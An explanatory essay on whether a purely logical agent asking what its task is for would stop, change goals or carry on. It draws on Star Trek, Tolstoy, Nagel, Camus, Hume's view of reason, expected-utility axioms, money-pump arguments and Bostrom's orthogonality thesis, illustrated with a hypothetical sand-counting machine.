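# Meaning, purpose and the purely logical agent, and what fiction can show about it

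## The question and the words it uses

A purely logical agent is an imagined mind that has accurate beliefs, chooses consistently and acts on nothing except its goals and its reasoning. Philosophers and AI researchers use such minds in thought experiments, and science fiction has many of them. A question that comes up in both the research and the fiction is what happens when someone gives a task to a machine that reasons without error and forgets nothing, and the machine asks what the task is for.

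The film *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979) offers one answer. A race of living machines finds a damaged space probe from Earth and takes its instructions literally. The probe was to "learn all that is learnable" and return the information to its creator, according to the script as quoted by Shmoop, a study-guide site. The machines build an enormous ship around the probe, and on the way home it gathers so much knowledge that it becomes conscious. It has learned everything it could, and it finds its existence empty. Shmoop also quotes Spock, the science officer who reads its mind, reporting that it is asking, "Is this all I am? Is there nothing more?"

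In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) expect the opposite from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They hold that such a system would use its intelligence to reach its goals and would not conclude that the goals are pointless. The difference between the film and the survey is partly a real disagreement about minds and partly a matter of wording, because "logical," "intelligent" and "goal" each have a loose everyday sense and a narrower technical one.

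### What an agent is made of

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The example is convenient because readers are unlikely to care about that goal themselves.

An *agent* is anything that observes an environment and acts on it. The sand counter has cameras to watch the beach and a scoop to sift it. A *belief* is something the agent takes to be true, usually with some degree of confidence. For example, the counter might think it 90 percent likely that last night's tide moved sand from one cove to the next. A *final goal* is what the agent pursues for its own sake, such as the counter's finished count. An *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The counter seeks electricity only because it can't count without it. Instrumental goals can change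 with the facts. If solar panels turn out to work better than a generator, the counter stops seeking diesel, but its final goal stays the same.

A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. The counter's utility function might assign 1 to a complete count, 0.4 to a count of half the island and 0 to no count. Combined with probabilities, these numbers determine which risky plan the agent chooses. Suppose a fast method has a 60 percent chance of completing the count and otherwise ruins the records, while a slow method is certain to cover half the island. The fast method has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and the slow one has 0.4, so the counter chooses the fast one. Multiplying every utility by ten would not change the choice, because the numbers represent only what the agent prefers and how strongly, not whether sand is worth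 counting.

Bostrom uses *intelligence* to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." A counter that studies the tides before it starts is more intelligent in this sense than one that has to start over every morning. Everitt and colleagues use a similar definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Bostrom knows that some philosophers also take "rationality" to include sensitivity to objective reasons. He chose the narrower sense because he wants to predict what a system would do, and a system can be formidable without that sensitivity.

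In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Maciej Cegłowski objects that nobody can define general intelligence except by pointing to human beings. For all anyone knows, he says, human-level intelligence is a trade-off, and existential despair might cripple anything much smarter. The objection has some force against the definitions above. If intelligence means success at achieving goals, a machine that abandons its task scores badly, so highly intelligent machines do not abandon their tasks by definition. We still wouldn't know whether machines tend to give up as they get better at reasoning. The definition is usable as long as it is taken to describe a skill and not to predict how machines will behave.

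In game theory, an agent with *perfect recall* remembers everything it has known and done. A counter with perfect recall never sifts the same cove twice by mistake.

### Three senses of "purely logical"

A mind can be purely logical in the sense that it draws only conclusions that must be true if its premises are. If the counter has sifted every cove on the island, and this is a cove on the island, then it has sifted this one. Inference of this kind derives statements from other statements and does not by itself lead to action. A program that checks mathematical proofs can do it flawlessly without having anything we would call an aim.

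A mind can also be purely logical in the sense that it chooses consistently. If it prefers a full count to half a count, and half a count to none, then it prefers a full count to none, and it doesn't change its ranking when someone describes the same options differently. Unlike valid inference, this kind of consistency requires preferences.

In ordinary talk, though, "purely logical" often means unemotional. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Of these, 624 said that AI can think logically and solve problems, and only 87 said that it can feel emotion. They may have been right about the systems they knew, but it would be a mistake to think that being logical is what makes a machine unemotional.

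Valid inference and consistent choice don't imply coldness. An argument's validity doesn't depend on the reasoner's mood, and a mother who puts her child's safety above everything else can have consistent preferences. Coldness doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. The stock example is Spock, the half-Vulcan officer of *Star Trek*, whose father's people suppress their emotions and try to live by logic. Julia Galef criticized his reasoning in a 2011 talk, "The Straw Vulcan," transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*. She took the title from the website TV Tropes, whose contributors use it for a character who represents reason in a story but reasons badly enough that passion and intuition can win.

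Luke Muehlhauser's *Why Spock is Not Rational*, a shorter version of Galef's case, identifies the episodes. In "The Galileo Seven," Spock's shuttle has crashed on a hostile planet, and he orders a show of superior weapons, expecting the inhabitants to weigh the odds and flee. They attack instead, and he calls their reaction illogical. But he has served for years among people who get angry when threatened, and he left that evidence out of his forecast. Galef counts this as a failure of epistemic rationality (getting one's beliefs to match the world). It led to a failure of instrumental rationality too, because the plan he based on that forecast did not work.

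In "The Immunity Syndrome," Spock declines to analyze a huge unknown object because he lacks information. Galef replies that getting more information is like buying a better sandwich. An extra dollar can be worth paying for a much better one, but $300 is too much for a slightly better one. In the same way, an agent that wants the best expected result weighs what it loses by waiting against what it is likely to learn. In "Charlie X," Spock loses at three-dimensional chess and calls his opponent's approach illogical. If the aim is to win, a method that wins can hardly be illogical, and Muehlhauser adds that a rational player uses intuition wherever it works better than slow deliberation.

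Galef is more careful about emotion itself. She grants that strong feeling distorts judgment, and that anxious people, for instance, overestimate risks. But she objects that Spock's picture of a decision begins with a goal and doesn't explain where the goal came from. Someone who preferred no state of the world to any other would never have a reason to do anything, however well they reasoned. She also retells a story from Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to a part of the brain that lets people react emotionally to their own thoughts. One such patient could still handle language and probabilities. When offered a pen or a cheap wallet, he took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, then went home and left a message asking to swap it for the pen.

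The patient is a single case, retold in a talk. The case is relevant to how human brains choose, but it does not show that every possible agent needs feelings. Galef says that people have goals only because they have emotions. That may well be true of people, but her argument about reasons to act requires only that the agent prefer some outcomes to others. The sand counter meets that condition if it ranks a full count above a partial one, whether or not it feels anything while counting. So "it doesn't care about anything" can mean that a machine has no feelings or that it has no preferences. A machine with no feelings may still work without rest, but one with no preferences does nothing, because it lacks preferences and not because it is logical.

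The film conflates these. In Shmoop's quotations, Spock calls the returning probe barren and cold despite its "pure logic," as though logic had left it nothing to live for. Yet the probe has crossed space to find its creator and insists on meeting in person, which an agent without preferences would not do.

Some admirers think Galef's criticism is unfair to the Vulcans. *On Straw Vulcan Rationality* says that *Star Trek*'s own record does not support the criticism, and Galef herself says that Vulcans have emotions and have learned to control them. People who know the series can best judge how well the label fits Spock. But the logical point holds for any character of the type. According to the Alignment Forum entry on the term, such a character fails because he is not actually being rational.

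### What the question might do to the agent

When the machine asks what its task is for, it might stop, swap its goal for another, come to pursue ends that humans find meaningful, or carry on as before.

Cegłowski gives the best-known picture of a machine that stops. In the animated series *Rick and Morty*, the inventor Rick builds a robot to pass butter. The robot first asks, "What is my purpose?" When Rick tells it, it stares at its hands in despair. Cegłowski uses the scene to argue against the idea that a very complex mind could have a very simple motive. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. The scene shows the outcome very well but leaves out the cause. A robot whose one final goal was to pass butter would have no reason to be disappointed by that purpose, so the despair makes sense only if the robot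 already wanted something more.

Bostrom describes circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they will trust it in a bargain. It might discard part of its utility function if that part is too unlikely to matter to be worth the storage it takes up. In both cases the agent makes the change because it serves the goals it already has. A machine that dropped its task because the task seemed pointless would need a reason that didn't come from its existing goals.

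A machine that replaces its goal would also need a reason to choose ends that humans find meaningful. Everitt and colleagues reject the belief that a highly intelligent system would see how dumb it is to make paperclips or compute decimals of pi, and would turn to art or human happiness instead. Someone who holds this belief has to explain why a machine that gave up counting grains of sand would not simply start counting leaves. In the film, the probe acquires human concerns by merging with a human officer, not by reasoning its way to them. Captain Kirk remarks, in Shmoop's *Star Trek* quotations, that "we gave it the ability to create its own sense of purpose."

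Alternatively, the question may leave the agent unmoved. Everitt and colleagues expect this, and it fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An unmoved agent may still be intelligent and have asked the question. Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, defines having a purpose as serving goals, either one's own or another's. In that sense the counter can quickly answer that the count serves the people who ordered it or the counter's own final goal, and it then goes back to counting on the beach. The counter may even have an instrumental reason to ask, since knowing what a count is for helps in deciding how exact it has to be.

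The question *constrains* an agent if it stops the agent, makes it change its goal, or leads it to ends humans find meaningful. The question has not constrained an agent that reflects for a week and then resumes counting toward the same goal.

Stories matter here because people first encountered much of what they believe about such minds in fiction. In a survey by Nader and colleagues, 560 people named entertainment media as a source of their information about AI, nearly as many as the 572 who named the news. Chatbots are now a more common first association than science fiction. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and about three in ten named chatbots, while about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction. But people have so far encountered flawless reasoners only in stories.

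## What the problem of meaning and purpose is, and whom it can trouble

Rick truthfully told the butter robot what he built it to do. The robot may have been asking something else, perhaps whether passing butter is worth doing, or whether anything is. People use "purpose" and "meaning" for all of these questions, and answering one well can leave the others unanswered.

### What a thing is for

A doorstop's purpose is to hold doors open because somebody made it or uses it for that. A thing has a purpose in this sense only in relation to someone. The sand-counting machine on Boracay may be a survey instrument to the ministry that ordered it and a towel rack to the children on the beach. An engineer who took it apart would not find a purpose among its parts, but she could not infer from this whether the count was worth making.

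Many people have hoped that a maker's purpose could also make a life worth living. According to Thaddeus Metz's survey *The Meaning of Life* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, revised June 2026), the most influential religious account in the West is that a life has meaning if and only if it fulfills a purpose God has assigned to it. Kurt Baier objected in 1957 that creating people with a purpose in mind would degrade them. In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel imagines us learning that another species had bred human beings for meat. We would then know our purpose, but our lives would be no more meaningful. Defenders of the religious view can reply that God's purpose is special because objective value comes from God. But then that value, rather than the purpose itself, would make life meaningful, and a maker who was not its source could not supply it. The people who launched the probe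 in *Star Trek* could tell it only its mission, which it already knew.

### What makes a life worth caring about

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, starts from things people do out of love. She visits her brother in the hospital and stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume. She doesn't think she does these things for her own benefit or out of duty. She groups practicing the cello and struggling with a philosophy article with them, because the value of something outside the person motivates these activities too.

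On her account, a life has meaning when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person does something about it. Someone who loves crosswords and does nothing else all day has the attraction, but crosswords aren't valuable enough to give her life meaning. Someone bored by nearly everything she does lacks the attraction, however valuable her work is. A course handout on Wolf from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) names three people whose lives lack meaning: Blob, who isn't engaged in anything; Useless, who is engaged in something without value; and Bankrupt, whose worthwhile project fails. It adds that being busy is not enough, since a person can be busy all day without being engaged in what she does.

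Wolf's view combines two older ones. Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on what a person cares about or aims at, and objectivists hold that some things are worth doing whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists silly projects that critics use against subjectivism, such as keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head or collecting a big ball of string, and counting sand would be a similar example. Some subjectivists accept that a life spent on such a project could be meaningful. Others say that meaning requires the right kind of attitude, for instance a desire that is part of who the person is.

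In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor tested the question with Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and gave him a craving to roll stones, so that he would always be doing what he wanted. A subjectivist can say that his life now has meaning, while Wolf's account implies that it doesn't, because rolling the stone is still worthless. But both sides can agree that he would keep rolling it, and the same is true of the sand counter.

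Wolf also notices that people apply the word differently to themselves and to others. Someone who complains that his own life lacks meaning usually feels that it is empty, but when he calls another person's life meaningless, he is more likely to be judging what that life is about. A visitor who watches the counter sift its ten-thousandth scoop and finds its existence bleak is making the second kind of judgment, and may be right even if the counter has no complaint. Most philosophers who have discussed animals and infants have denied that non-persons can have meaning in their lives, though several have recently argued that they can. If the majority are right and the counter is not a person, its existence lacks meaning whatever it counts, but we can't infer from this whether it will go on counting.

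### Whether anything matters from the widest point of view

People with worthwhile work that they love can still wonder whether any of it matters in the end. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of "the point of view of the universe," from which one considers a life in relation to all times and places. David Benatar argues that from this point of view our lives lack the greatest kind of meaning, because 75 years on one planet amount to very little beside billions of years and billions of light-years. He grants that a life can have meaning to a family or a society. Some critics in Metz's survey reply that cosmic significance is the wrong measure for a human life. Others reply that our lives might have cosmic significance, for example if nothing else in the universe had dignity.

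Quentin Smith reached the bleak conclusion that nothing anyone does can increase the total value of the universe. He assumed that every region of space has some positive value, that these values add up, and that space is infinite. The universe then already contains infinite value, and adding any finite amount leaves the total infinite. One can doubt that empty space has value, or say that meaning comes from being a source of value and not from raising the total. But even if the argument works, its effect on an agent depends on the agent's goals. A machine whose only goal was to increase the total would learn that it could not make progress, while the sand counter, which never had that goal, would learn only that its count had no effect on the total.

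### Tolstoy's "and what then?"

The best-known account of a person brought to a halt by these questions is Tolstoy's *A Confession* (1884). Tolstoy was not yet 50, healthy and famous, with a good marriage and a large estate. While planning for the estate, he would think that he would soon have 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses, "and what then?" When he thought about his books, he told himself that he might become more famous than Gogol, Pushkin or Shakespeare, and he could not say what would come of that either. He felt he had to know why he was doing something before he could do it. "My life came to a standstill," he writes, and he began taking precautions against killing himself.

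He looked for an answer in every branch of knowledge he could reach. He found exact answers in the experimental sciences, but to questions he hadn't asked, such as what the stars are made of. Philosophers did address his question, but they only restated it in a more complicated form. The film's probe has much the same experience after learning everything it can.

Tolstoy's reasoning is a regress in which each end seems good only for the sake of something later, and the series ends in death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as the argument that life has meaning only if something is worth doing, that a thing is worth doing only if it makes a permanent difference to the world, and that making such a difference requires being immortal. Critics usually attack the claim about permanence. Sparing someone pain, for instance, seems worth doing even though both of you will die.

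*A Confession* is good evidence that a person can experience this reasoning as paralyzing, but weaker evidence that the reasoning caused the paralysis. Tolstoy had worried about how to live since before his marriage, and he says that family life then completely diverted him from the search for a general meaning. This lasted about fifteen years, during which he wrote *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina*, so he did not lack intelligence. Even in the crisis he could do mental work for eight or ten hours at a stretch. But his family and his art no longer gave him pleasure, and he compares them to drops of honey that have stopped tasting sweet. A modern reader may suspect depression, although Tolstoy denied that he was mentally ill. If he was depressed, the loss of pleasure may have made the argument convincing, rather than the reverse. He is looking back years later, and we can't tell from his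 account which came first.

He also separates the belief that life is meaningless from the distress it caused him. If he had simply understood that life had no meaning, he says, he could have borne it quietly, like a man who lives in a wood and knows there is no way out. Instead he was like a man lost in a wood, who rushes about looking for the road even though every step confuses him further. The lost man is desperate to leave, though he may believe the same things about the wood as the man who lives there.

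Tolstoy's crisis eased when he turned away from his own circle to "the simple labouring folk" and the religious meaning they gave to life. They lived without needing a final reason to justify all the others, and he had not found one himself.

### Nagel's mouse and Camus's Sisyphus

Nagel thinks the regress argument requires something impossible, that every reason rest on a further reason outside it. Chains of justification end all the time within life. It is reasonable to take an aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child from touching a hot stove, without any further purpose. If someone insisted on a further reason, the chain would still have to end somewhere. No life could meet the argument's requirement, so our failure to meet it is not a special defect of our lives.

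He is also unimpressed by the thought that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. By the same reasoning, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering. Living longer wouldn't help either. If a life of 70 years is absurd, he says, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd.

Nagel does think human life is absurd, but for another reason. An ordinary situation is absurd when there is a glaring mismatch between what someone is attempting and how things are, as when a man gives an elaborate speech for a motion that has already passed. People take their own lives seriously, and they put great effort into their work, their health and how they look to others. They can also step back and watch themselves as they might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand. From there, everything they care about looks open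 to doubt. Stepping back shows them that their reasons rest on habits and responses they could defend only by arguing in a circle, but it doesn't show them what really matters. Then they return to their lives and take them as seriously as before. Nagel thinks life is absurd because people can't give up either the seriousness or the doubt.

A mouse strives too, but its life isn't absurd, because it can't step back and see that it is only a mouse. If it became self-aware, it would have to go back to its small, frantic life, unable to answer its doubts or abandon its purposes. The sand counter might be like the self-aware mouse. It could model itself accurately, find no argument that sand is worth counting, and still return to the beach and finish the count. Its existence might then be absurd in Nagel's sense.

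Nagel also sees no reason for despair. If nothing matters, then the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either, and someone who despairs over it is still treating it as if it mattered a great deal. We can live with the absurdity ironically instead.

In *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), Camus recommends defiance instead. He says in a later preface that the essay attempts to resolve the problem of suicide. He argues that the absurd comes from the meeting of human need with "the unreasonable silence of the world," and that a person should keep both in view and live in constant revolt, without false hope. His Sisyphus knows that the stone will roll down again and walks back to it anyway. "His fate belongs to him," Camus writes, concluding that we must imagine Sisyphus happy.

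Nagel finds this romantic and slightly self-pitying. He also thinks Camus is wrong to locate the problem in the world's silence. A person could step back and have doubts in any world, so Nagel places the conflict inside us. Both think the person is part of the cause, and neither thinks the person ought to stop causing it. Unlike Taylor's Sisyphus, Camus's still wants an answer he will never get.

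### The argument in four premises

People who expect a purely logical machine to give up, or to adopt human goals, seldom set out their reasons step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction that no single author defends in this form.

1. A capable reasoner asks of every end, including its own, whether it is worth pursuing.
2. Reasoning either finds no answer or finds a true one.
3. A purely logical agent does not pursue what it cannot justify.
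4. The true answer, if there is one, matches what humans find meaningful.

The conclusion is that a purely logical agent either stops or comes to share human ends. Tolstoy's standstill is the human model for stopping. People who believe a superintelligence would see how dumb paperclips are and turn to art expect a version of the second outcome.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. Premise 3 covers only what the agent will not pursue. For the agent to take up human ends, discovering that they are worthwhile would also have to motivate it, which is a separate claim. Premise 4 depends on there being a single answer for everyone, as moral realists hold about at least some moral questions. If the subjectivists are right about meaning, the true answer for the sand counter might be to count sand.

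Premise 2 does not distinguish between the counter discovering that counting sand is worthless and only failing to find a further reason to do it. Nagel's aspirin example shows that failing to find a further reason need not count against an end. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about what a capable reasoner can ask, but whether it does ask depends on what it wants to know and what else it could do with the time.

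The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and a remark of Nagel's seems to support it. He writes that if people tried to rely entirely on reason, and pressed it hard, their lives and beliefs would collapse, and that they keep going because they take the world and their lives for granted. The purely logical agent need not collapse in this way, because it acts on its goals as well as its reasoning, and it can have a goal without an argument for it.

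### What a mind needs to have the problem

To be troubled by the question, a mind must represent itself as having ends. It must also be able to doubt an end, which means seeing that it could have had a different one and asking what reasons there are for this one. A thermostat can do neither. The mind must also persistently want its ends to be justified, strongly enough that failing to find a justification disturbs the rest of what it does.

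The sand counter could meet the first two conditions without the third. It might know that it counts sand, that other agents do other things, and that no argument shows that counting is better than leaving the beach alone. It could store all this as ordinary fact, just as it stores the time the tide turns. Tolstoy's man who lives quietly in the wood is in a similar position. David Wiggins, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, says that the will "craves objective reasons" and often could not go forward unless it thought it had them. That may well be true of human beings, and the craving is so familiar that it is easy to mistake for a part of reasoning.

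A mind that wishes for justification pursues it as an end in itself and may give up other things to get it. Suppose two counters reason equally well and agree that nothing justifies counting sand. The first assigns a utility of 1 to a complete count and 0 to no count. The second does the same but subtracts 2 if it has spent its time on an end it could not justify. If both are certain to finish once they start, counting has a utility of 1 for the first and 1 − 2 = −1 for the second, while stopping has a utility of 0 for each. So the first counts and the second stops. They have the same beliefs and make no errors, but act differently because they want different things.

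The wish can't come from logic alone. "I have no justification for counting" doesn't imply anything about what to do unless the agent also accepts a principle such as "pursue only what you can justify." An agent can reject that principle without contradicting itself. If it accepts the principle, it can ask what justifies it. If it finds nothing, then by its own standard it should give up the principle along with the counting. If it keeps the principle anyway, it is pursuing something it can't justify, and it could have kept counting the sand without a justification too. Stopping doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the agent would also have to justify sitting idle on the beach.

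Some philosophers in the tradition of Kant would reject this. They hold that acting at all means acting for reasons one can endorse on reflection, so any agent able to doubt its ends is already committed to justifying them. If they are right, the first counter is confused about what it is doing. But they would have to show that it reasons badly or fails to act, not just that we find it shallow. Without that argument, premise 3 is true of the second counter and false of the first, although both are purely logical.

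## The case that instrumental rationality is neutral between ends

The two sand counters reason equally well, yet one counts and the other stops. David Hume argued in 1739 that no amount of further reasoning would be enough to give such agents the same ends. In the twentieth century, the mathematical theory of choice made part of his view precise.

### Hume on what reasoning can do

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason and passion can never conflict, though moralists had long described them as rivals for control of a person. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as strong feelings. He thinks reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. When a merchant adds up what he owes someone, the sum affects what he does only because he wants to pay. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another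 can't concern us if we are indifferent to both. The sand counter will act on the discovery that a spring tide uncovers a sandbar, but a machine that cared only about trees could learn the same fact and do nothing.

Hume infers that reason can't prevent an action either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason alone can't produce one. This is what he means when he calls reason "the slave of the passions," and it bears on premise 3, that a purely logical agent does not pursue what it cannot justify. If a machine stops because it finds no justification for counting, on Hume's account it must already have had a desire that this finding frustrated.

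Hume allows that we can call a desire unreasonable in two cases. I may want a fruit because I wrongly believe it is delicious, or I may choose a means that won't get me what I want. Either way the error is in a belief, and the desire disappears when I correct it. Without such an error, reason can neither justify nor condemn the desire. It is not contrary to reason, Hume writes, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." He says the same about choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, so he isn't defending selfishness. We can call the first preference monstrous and the second saintly or foolish, but neither involves a mistake about the facts.

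New information can still greatly change what an agent does. Suppose the counter sifts sand only because it believes a ministry needs the figure, and then it learns that the ministry closed years ago. It will stop because the count was only ever an instrumental goal, though an observer might think it had decided its purpose was worthless.

Hume also explains why people might think that reason has ends of its own. Some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, usually cause little disturbance in the mind. People mistake these desires for reasoning because they are just as calm. The wish for a meaningful life may be another desire of this kind, though Hume doesn't discuss it.

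His argument depends on his account of reasoning. It would fail at its first step if we could discover by reasoning that something is worth wanting, and that discovery could move us by itself. Many philosophers think this is possible. Decision theory makes no assumption about it, because it starts with an agent that already has preferences.

### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard version in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes theories of this kind as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The theory is about preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

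- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a gamble that gives B or else C at least as much as one that gives A or else C at the same odds.

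Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, with a finite number of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent always acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some fixed utility function u. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic or have any numbers in mind.

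The theorem also shows how such numbers come from an agent's preferences between gambles. The counter gave a full count a utility of 1, half a count 0.4 and no count 0. This means it is indifferent between half a count for certain and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of a full count and a 60 percent chance of none. If the gamble had to offer a 70 percent chance of a full count for the counter to be indifferent, half a count would have a utility of 0.7.

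If u represents a set of preferences, so does any function u' = a·u + b, where a is greater than 0. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the new expected utility is a times the old one plus b, and the lotteries stay in the same order. With a = 10 and b = 3, the counter's three outcomes have utilities of 13, 7 and 3. Its fast method has an expected utility of 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9 and its slow one has 7, so it still chooses the fast one.

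Since b can be any number, the zero on a utility scale is as arbitrary as the zero on a Celsius thermometer. A counter that found a 0 beside some outcome in its own utility function could not conclude that the outcome was worthless. We also cannot compare the numbers of different agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays identically, though one would be thrilled with the top choice and the other merely finds it the least bad. A nurse and the sand counter might each assign 1 to their favorite outcome, but that would not show that a recovered patient and a finished count are equally good.

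### Paperclips and patients

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan A produces 100 units of something with probability 0.8 and otherwise produces nothing. Plan B produces 70 units for certain. The agent's utility is linear in units, so each additional unit is worth as much to it as the one before. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80 and plan B has 70, so the agent chooses A.

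The unit could be a paperclip or a cured patient. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants cures do the same calculation and choose the same plan. If the chance of success fell below 0.7, both would switch to plan B.

A hospital director might object that she would never gamble with 70 patients she was sure of saving. The axioms allow this too. If her utility is the square root of the number cured, plan A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and plan B about 8.4, so she takes the certain 70. A paperclip maker with the same square-root utility would also take the certain 70. The shape of an agent's utility function determines how cautious it is, whatever its goal.

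The same holds for every choice the theory covers, because the axioms use only letters to stand for outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they still do after we swap two outcomes throughout. The sand counter, for example, ranks a full count first and no count last. If we swap the two, we get a machine that prefers to leave the sand uncounted, and its preferences are just as consistent. Axioms of this kind therefore cannot favor the ends that humans find meaningful.

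An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the four axioms, since we can give every outcome the same utility. So a machine that sees no point in anything can be consistent. But the counter that wants to finish its count is consistent too, and nothing in the axioms would lead it from its preferences to indifference.

### What the axioms rule out

Gustafsson (2022) tells a story in *Money-Pump Arguments* about a job offer in 1955. The candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each gives him more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. The dean first offers him the full professorship. The candidate pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another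 $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get back the full professorship. He then has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to repeat the trades.

A candidate who foresaw that he would pay for the last exchange could avoid the loss by accepting the assistant professorship and stopping there. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean first asks for a small fee to make no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backward. At the last offer he would take the assistant post, since he prefers it to the full one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. So refusing the fee would leave him an associate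 professor, and he would rather be a full professor, even minus the fee. He pays, though he could have kept the full professorship for free by turning down every offer.

The candidate loses by his own standards, and we can see this without asking whether prestige is worth wanting. A doctor with circular preferences among three treatments could be exploited in the same way, however good her cause, while a paperclip maker with transitive preferences could not.

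Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone like the dean ever turns up, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. Bostrom takes a more practical view of a similar argument about inconsistent probabilities. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving some inconsistencies alone and saves the effort of removing them. So a very capable machine might not be perfectly consistent.

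Not everyone accepts the axioms even as rules of consistency. The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from each, so by independence the preference should not reverse, but few of these people think they have made a mistake.

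Continuity is also open to doubt, since it excludes absolute priorities. A father who would not accept even the tiniest risk to his child's life for $10 violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never take such a gamble with their own lives will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps against violations of the other three axioms, but only something close to a money pump against violations of continuity. If the axiom holds, it rules out both the father's absolute priority and, equally, a counter that would refuse the tiniest risk of missing a grain, whatever it could gain.

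A harder problem for neutrality is how to decide when two outcomes are the same. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem to run in a circle. But the person might explain that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. Staying home then counts as two outcomes, which makes four in total, and the circle disappears. This explanation is sensible, but if people could divide outcomes however they liked, they could explain away any circle, and transitivity would rule out nothing.

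Gustafsson solves the problem by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. This requires judging which differences are worth caring about, and the axioms don't settle that. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), John Broome uses the problem to challenge what he calls moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans accept this for individual preferences but hold that some patterns of preference are irrational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate position by arguing that standard decision theory starts from a description that already captures whatever matters to the agent. Whether that description is legitimate is a separate question.

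Broome's challenge shows that decision theory may need outside help, but not necessarily much. A rule against inventing distinctions would stop the candidate from explaining away his circular preferences, and it would not rank sand below patients. A rule that did rank them would need a separate defense.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind that can outthink every human could have a goal as odd as counting grains of sand. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. Decision theory describes agents that are already consistent, so it doesn't establish whether such a mind is possible.

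He qualifies the claim with "more or less" and "in principle," and gives reasons for both. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A system only really has a goal if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and making that connection may take some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

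Hume's theory would support the thesis. If beliefs alone never motivate, then no belief an agent acquires through its intelligence can by itself give it a goal. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong. An agent might have some standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Or high intelligence might not bring with it the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or someone might build a powerful planning system so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires, and direct it at any goal they chose.

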